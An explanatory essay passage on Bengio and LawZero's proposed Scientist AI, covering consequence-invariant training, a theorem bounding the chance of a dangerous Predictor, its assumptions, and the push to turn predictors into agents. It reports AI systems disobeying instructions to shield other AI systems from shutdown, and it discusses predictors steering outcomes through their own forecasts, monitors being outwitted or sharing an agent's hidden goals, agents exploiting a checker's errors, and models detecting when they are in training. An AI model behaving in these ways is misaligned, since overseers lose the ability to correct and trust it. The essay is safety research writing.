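Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't yet give a finished algorithm for it. It will also sometimes be hard to decide what counts as a fact. They treat a communicated scientific theory as a communication act, yet LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its examples of factual statements. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough for a claim to change category. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Rob Wiblin suggested that today's language models could do most of the labelling for an early version, and Bengio said that this was the plan. The labels would then contain those models' mistakes.

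### Training that never sees the results

Scientist AI relies on consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's answers on the world never influence what it learns. The developers fix the dataset before training starts and score the Predictor only on how closely it matches the posterior for that dataset. They may not reward it for the real or predicted effects of its answers, or choose between versions by how often each version's published forecasts come true. They can include later observations in a larger dataset, but only for a new training run.

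A medical adviser trained by RL on patients' ratings could learn to tell them that their drug works, whether or not it does, and a model trained to imitate forum users would say whatever they say. The Predictor's training doesn't reward it for pleasing patients or sounding like forum users.

Consequence-invariance alone doesn't distinguish Scientist AI from a language model that has only learned to predict a fixed archive, since nothing that model writes affects its training either. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that such a model isn't goal-directed as a predictor of text, although developers can easily make it goal-directed with RL or a few instructions. Contextualisation addresses a separate problem, which is that a model of human text also learns to reproduce human goals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown.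 He finds this hard to explain by RL, because the system gains nothing from it, but people often protect others like themselves.

The Predictor still has to model how its answers affect people, so its training includes questions such as "How likely is a bank run if this system announces a 10% chance of one?" The scaffold can use the answers to look for a forecast that stays correct after publication. In the newspaper's case, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all stay correct, and the scaffold could choose 10% because its designers had listed a bank run as a harm. This moves the choice from the network to code that people can read, but the designers are still deciding what happens to the bank. The method also needs accurate answers about announcements that the system never makes, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem.

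Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them must not change how training treats a Predictor. They illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one each step. The Predictor announces the chance of a move up, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. Since all of these announcements are honest, accuracy doesn't determine which one the Predictor makes. It could hold the number near 10 by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

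Swapping up and down turns 5 into −5, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 75% at 5 has to announce 25% at −5. To bring the number to 10, it would have to announce 75% at both, so it can't steer towards 10. It can still hold the number near 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The protection depends on whether the world contains a symmetry that moves the harmful outcome. A half-trained network will also make lopsided errors, so the researchers require consequence invariance of the training process, not of every network it passes through. They concede that this property is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

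### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

No real network will match the posterior exactly. Training produces many imperfect Predictors, and one of them might underestimate harm in just the way that allows a disaster. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

The argument starts from the idea that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In Bengio and colleagues' illustration, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is that 100 healthy users become severely ill. The chatbot would need to get about 100 dangerous replies past the Predictor for each user, so the Predictor would have to make about 10,000 errors in the same direction. Training starts from a network with random settings, and very few such networks would make all of those errors. Training also provides no direct signal that favours dangerous Predictors over harmless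 ones.

To turn this into a theorem, the researchers sort Predictors into narrow bands by training score, so that each band contains Predictors that are about equally accurate. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the scaffold's checks in place, raises the odds of the harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Then, at every step of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

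R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is also a trillion, the limit is 1, which doesn't rule out any probability.

The proof takes only a few lines once we assume that C exists, so the result's value depends on how large C and R are, and nobody can calculate either. To give a sense of scale, the researchers suppose that 1% of Predictors make any given one of the 10,000 errors and that the errors are independent. R would then be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

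Neural network errors often have a common cause, so it is a poor guess that they are independent. A network that treated all slow psychological harm as negligible could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. If one in a million Predictors in some band had this flaw, R would be at least one in a million. The design reserves a minimum share of training for questions about harm, so a Predictor with a broad flaw should get a worse score. This would move it to another band but would not make it safe.

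An appendix gives a more detailed limit for the share of dangerous Predictors in one band:

share ≤ exp( K + K₀ + log N − dΨ )

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns become rarer as d grows. N is the number of patterns that would cause the harm. K₀ allows for a biased starting point. K covers accidental clues, such as a measurement used in training that happens to be unusual for dangerous Predictors. The researchers expect K and log N to grow with the number of errors the harm requires, perhaps 10,000, and d to grow with the number of questions the Predictor can answer, which is vastly larger. But they acknowledge that the advantage can disappear if equally accurate networks mostly differ in ways that matter for the harm.

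Experiments could refute the argument more easily than confirm it. If testers found many dangerous Predictors in one band, R could not be small, but failing to find any would prove little. Sampling random networks would not help, because practically none would score as well as a trained one. The researchers also suggest checking whether anything that can be measured during training predicts which of two equally accurate networks is dangerous. If something does, training might be accidentally selecting for the dangerous one.

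A simpler result in the paper doesn't assume that C is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. This result doesn't cover the imperfect Predictors that people could build in practice.

### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The full case for the Predictor needs several assumptions:

1. The data contain enough information about the world, and nobody has selected them to steer the Predictor.
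2. The prior gives some weight to a correct model of the world and doesn't favour particular outcomes.
3. Factual questions make the network report what is probably true, not what people would say.
4. Dangerous Predictors are rare among equally accurate ones, and training doesn't make them much more common.
5. The exact posterior would be safe to use with the scaffold's checks in place.

The third assumption could fail without anyone noticing. The network might learn to interpret "the drug works" as "a careful doctor would write that the drug works". The two usually agree, but they differ where doctors are wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that the right meaning should explain more of the data, because the same sentence has to fit measurements, translations and contradictory claims, but they regard this as something to test. They also admit that a network could have internal beliefs that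 it never puts into words, so asking it questions may not reveal all of them.

The fifth is an assumption because small risks can add up. If each answer raises the odds of harm by 1%, a limit on individual answers might allow all of them. A thousand such answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000.

The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If the data contain no sign that the epilepsy drug damages the liver, the Predictor will miss the danger, and so will the check on its answer. The theorem could still count this Predictor as safe, because harm is measured by what the posterior predicts, not by what actually happens. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, several Predictors that interact, or larger agents built around a Predictor. The designers also have to choose which harms to check for.

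Misuse is a large exception. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks people are probably more likely to use AI to build a dictatorship than to lose control of it by accident. Someone could also remove the check for harm. He therefore wants international agreements as well as safer designs.

### Modelling itself, and learning causes without experiments

One objection is that a good predictor has to model itself, because its answers change what people do. A system that can model how to influence people might start doing so. Cohen and Hutter defended imitators by arguing that a goal-directed subroutine would probably model its actions as having no effect on the world. That defence doesn't apply to Scientist AI, because the Predictor is trained to account for the effects of its answers.

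Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict the effects of its answers without choosing answers for their effects, just as it can predict a murderer's behaviour without becoming a murderer. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one answer to the next. A hidden subroutine would have to produce coordinated errors across many separate questions, and the researchers argue that such patterns are rare. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how strong the case is that C and R are small.

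Another objection is that nobody can learn what causes what just by observing. Suppose people who take the drug have fewer seizures. The drug may work, or people with mild epilepsy may be more likely to take it, or those who recover may be more likely to post about it. More posts of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. A researcher could give the drug to a random half of a group of volunteers, but the Predictor can't run a trial.

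The predictor can still learn from trials that people have run. It can also use ordinary assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right about everyday causes. This leaves the questions nobody has tested, which are often the ones scientists most want to answer.

For those, Bengio proposes using the Predictor to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if one is true and 10% of the time if the other is. Settling which theory is true would take 1 bit of information, and this experiment provides 0.53 bits on average. An experiment with the same chance of a positive result under both theories provides none. A separate system could rank experiments by how much information they provide on average and reject those that the Predictor predicts would be harmful. But a system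 that chooses and runs experiments is an agent, so it needs its own safety argument.

### The pressure to turn answers into actions

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only answer questions will lose out to systems that act. An adviser has to wait for a person to read and carry out its advice, which is too slow for work such as trading shares. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can learn which data to look at, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. A company with a question-answering system would therefore have a strong incentive to turn it into an agent.

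Bengio and colleagues reply that only the Predictor has to be free of goals. The code around it can search databases, run programs and take other actions, as long as people can inspect the rules it follows. They let the system use a tool to improve its answer to the current question, but they don't let it train the Predictor on the results of the system's actions. They concede that such training would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove. It would also be the most direct way to give the Predictor the advantages Branwen describes.

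Bengio's answer is that the Predictor could learn from other agents' experience. He told 80,000 Hours that it could study records of what any agent did and what happened next. Developers could then build an agent that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose one plan for an errand has a 90% chance of success and an 8% chance of harm, while another has an 80% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of harm. If the chance of harm were limited to 1%, the agent would choose the second plan, even though it is less likely to succeed.

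A powerful search for good plans could also find the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor wrongly approves one in every 10,000 harmful plans, an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. Bengio proposes two remedies. The network would estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the agent could reject plans for which the answers are too uncertain. Developers would also train the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, and avoid optimizing the first strongly where the second is unreliable.

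Bengio says that similar mathematics can give these agents a similar guarantee. The July paper doesn't cover them, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as current research. So if Branwen is right about what companies will want, the published theorem applies to the less competitive product.

### What exists by late 2026

LawZero plans to start with a Predictor that checks other companies' agents and blocks actions that seem too risky. Companies already use AI monitors, but Bengio objects that a small monitor may be easy to outwit and a large one may share the hidden goals of the agent it checks. Checking an agent with a Predictor of equal size would roughly double the computation, though he expects a specialised Predictor to need less. An agent built around the Predictor would have to be about as large as the leading models, and LawZero couldn't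 afford to train one that size by itself.

The evidence so far is almost entirely theoretical. The July paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments on a Predictor, and LawZero doesn't seem to have published any elsewhere. LawZero's *Research* page describes one experiment, which tested whether existing language models can detect when someone has altered their internal activity. They often could, in many cases with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model might use signs of such changes to tell when it is in training, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

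Bengio wants to begin with models of under 10 billion parameters, trained from scratch, and to fine-tune larger existing models on contextualised data. He hopes to show that deception falls without any loss of ability. The theorem's guarantee wouldn't cover the fine-tuned models, because it requires a random starting point. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

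That may be too late, because companies are already building highly capable agents and compete too hard to wait for a safer design. Wiblin presented Bengio with an argument for improving today's methods instead. If fixing their worst problems cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, that reduces the risk four times as much as a new design that cuts it from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. He also hopes that a rough early Predictor could allow time to build a better one, by catching some harmful actions that existing monitors miss.
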